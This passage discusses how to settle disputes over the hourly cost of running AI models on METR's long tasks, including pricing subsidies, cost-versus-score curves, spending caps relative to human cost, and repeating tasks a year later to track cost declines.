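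The compute a model uses today is also no evidence of the minimum its capabilities could ever require, as the small Llama model that matched GPT-4 on programming problems showed. Erdil's reply to Max H doesn't depend on today's figure being a minimum, because people have decisions to make before a model that needs less compute arrives.

Even for decisions made today, the price of running a model can differ from the cost of the computing. Zhu notes that companies may subsidise prices or set them for strategic reasons, so a published price may be too low to last. It may also be higher than what a large customer pays, because discounts for large customers are mostly secret.

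### What would settle the dispute over hourly costs

A commenter on Redwood's post suggested checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the models' time horizons. That is the right comparison, provided the costs exclude computing that didn't improve the result. METR (2026) has described the curves it would need, which show how each agent's and each human's score on a task rises with spending. An evaluator would then compare what each must spend to reach the same score.

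With such curves for each leading model at release, an evaluator could plot the hourly cost at the sweet spot and at the saturation point against the date. If Ord is right, both costs will rise. If Redwood is right, models will do longer tasks each year when the evaluator caps spending at, say, a tenth of human cost. If task lengths grow quickly under the cap, most of the progress doesn't depend on unsustainable spending, even if the record results do.

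To test Epoch AI's reply, evaluators would have to return to the same tasks a year later and find the cheapest model that can do them. If the hourly cost of new capabilities rises by a factor of a each year and the cost of old ones falls by a factor of b, the delay grows by log a / log b years per year. The tasks should be private, and the costs should include failed attempts. METR warns that many comparisons with humans stop being useful once models become very good, so evaluators will need longer tasks and will have to pay people to do them.
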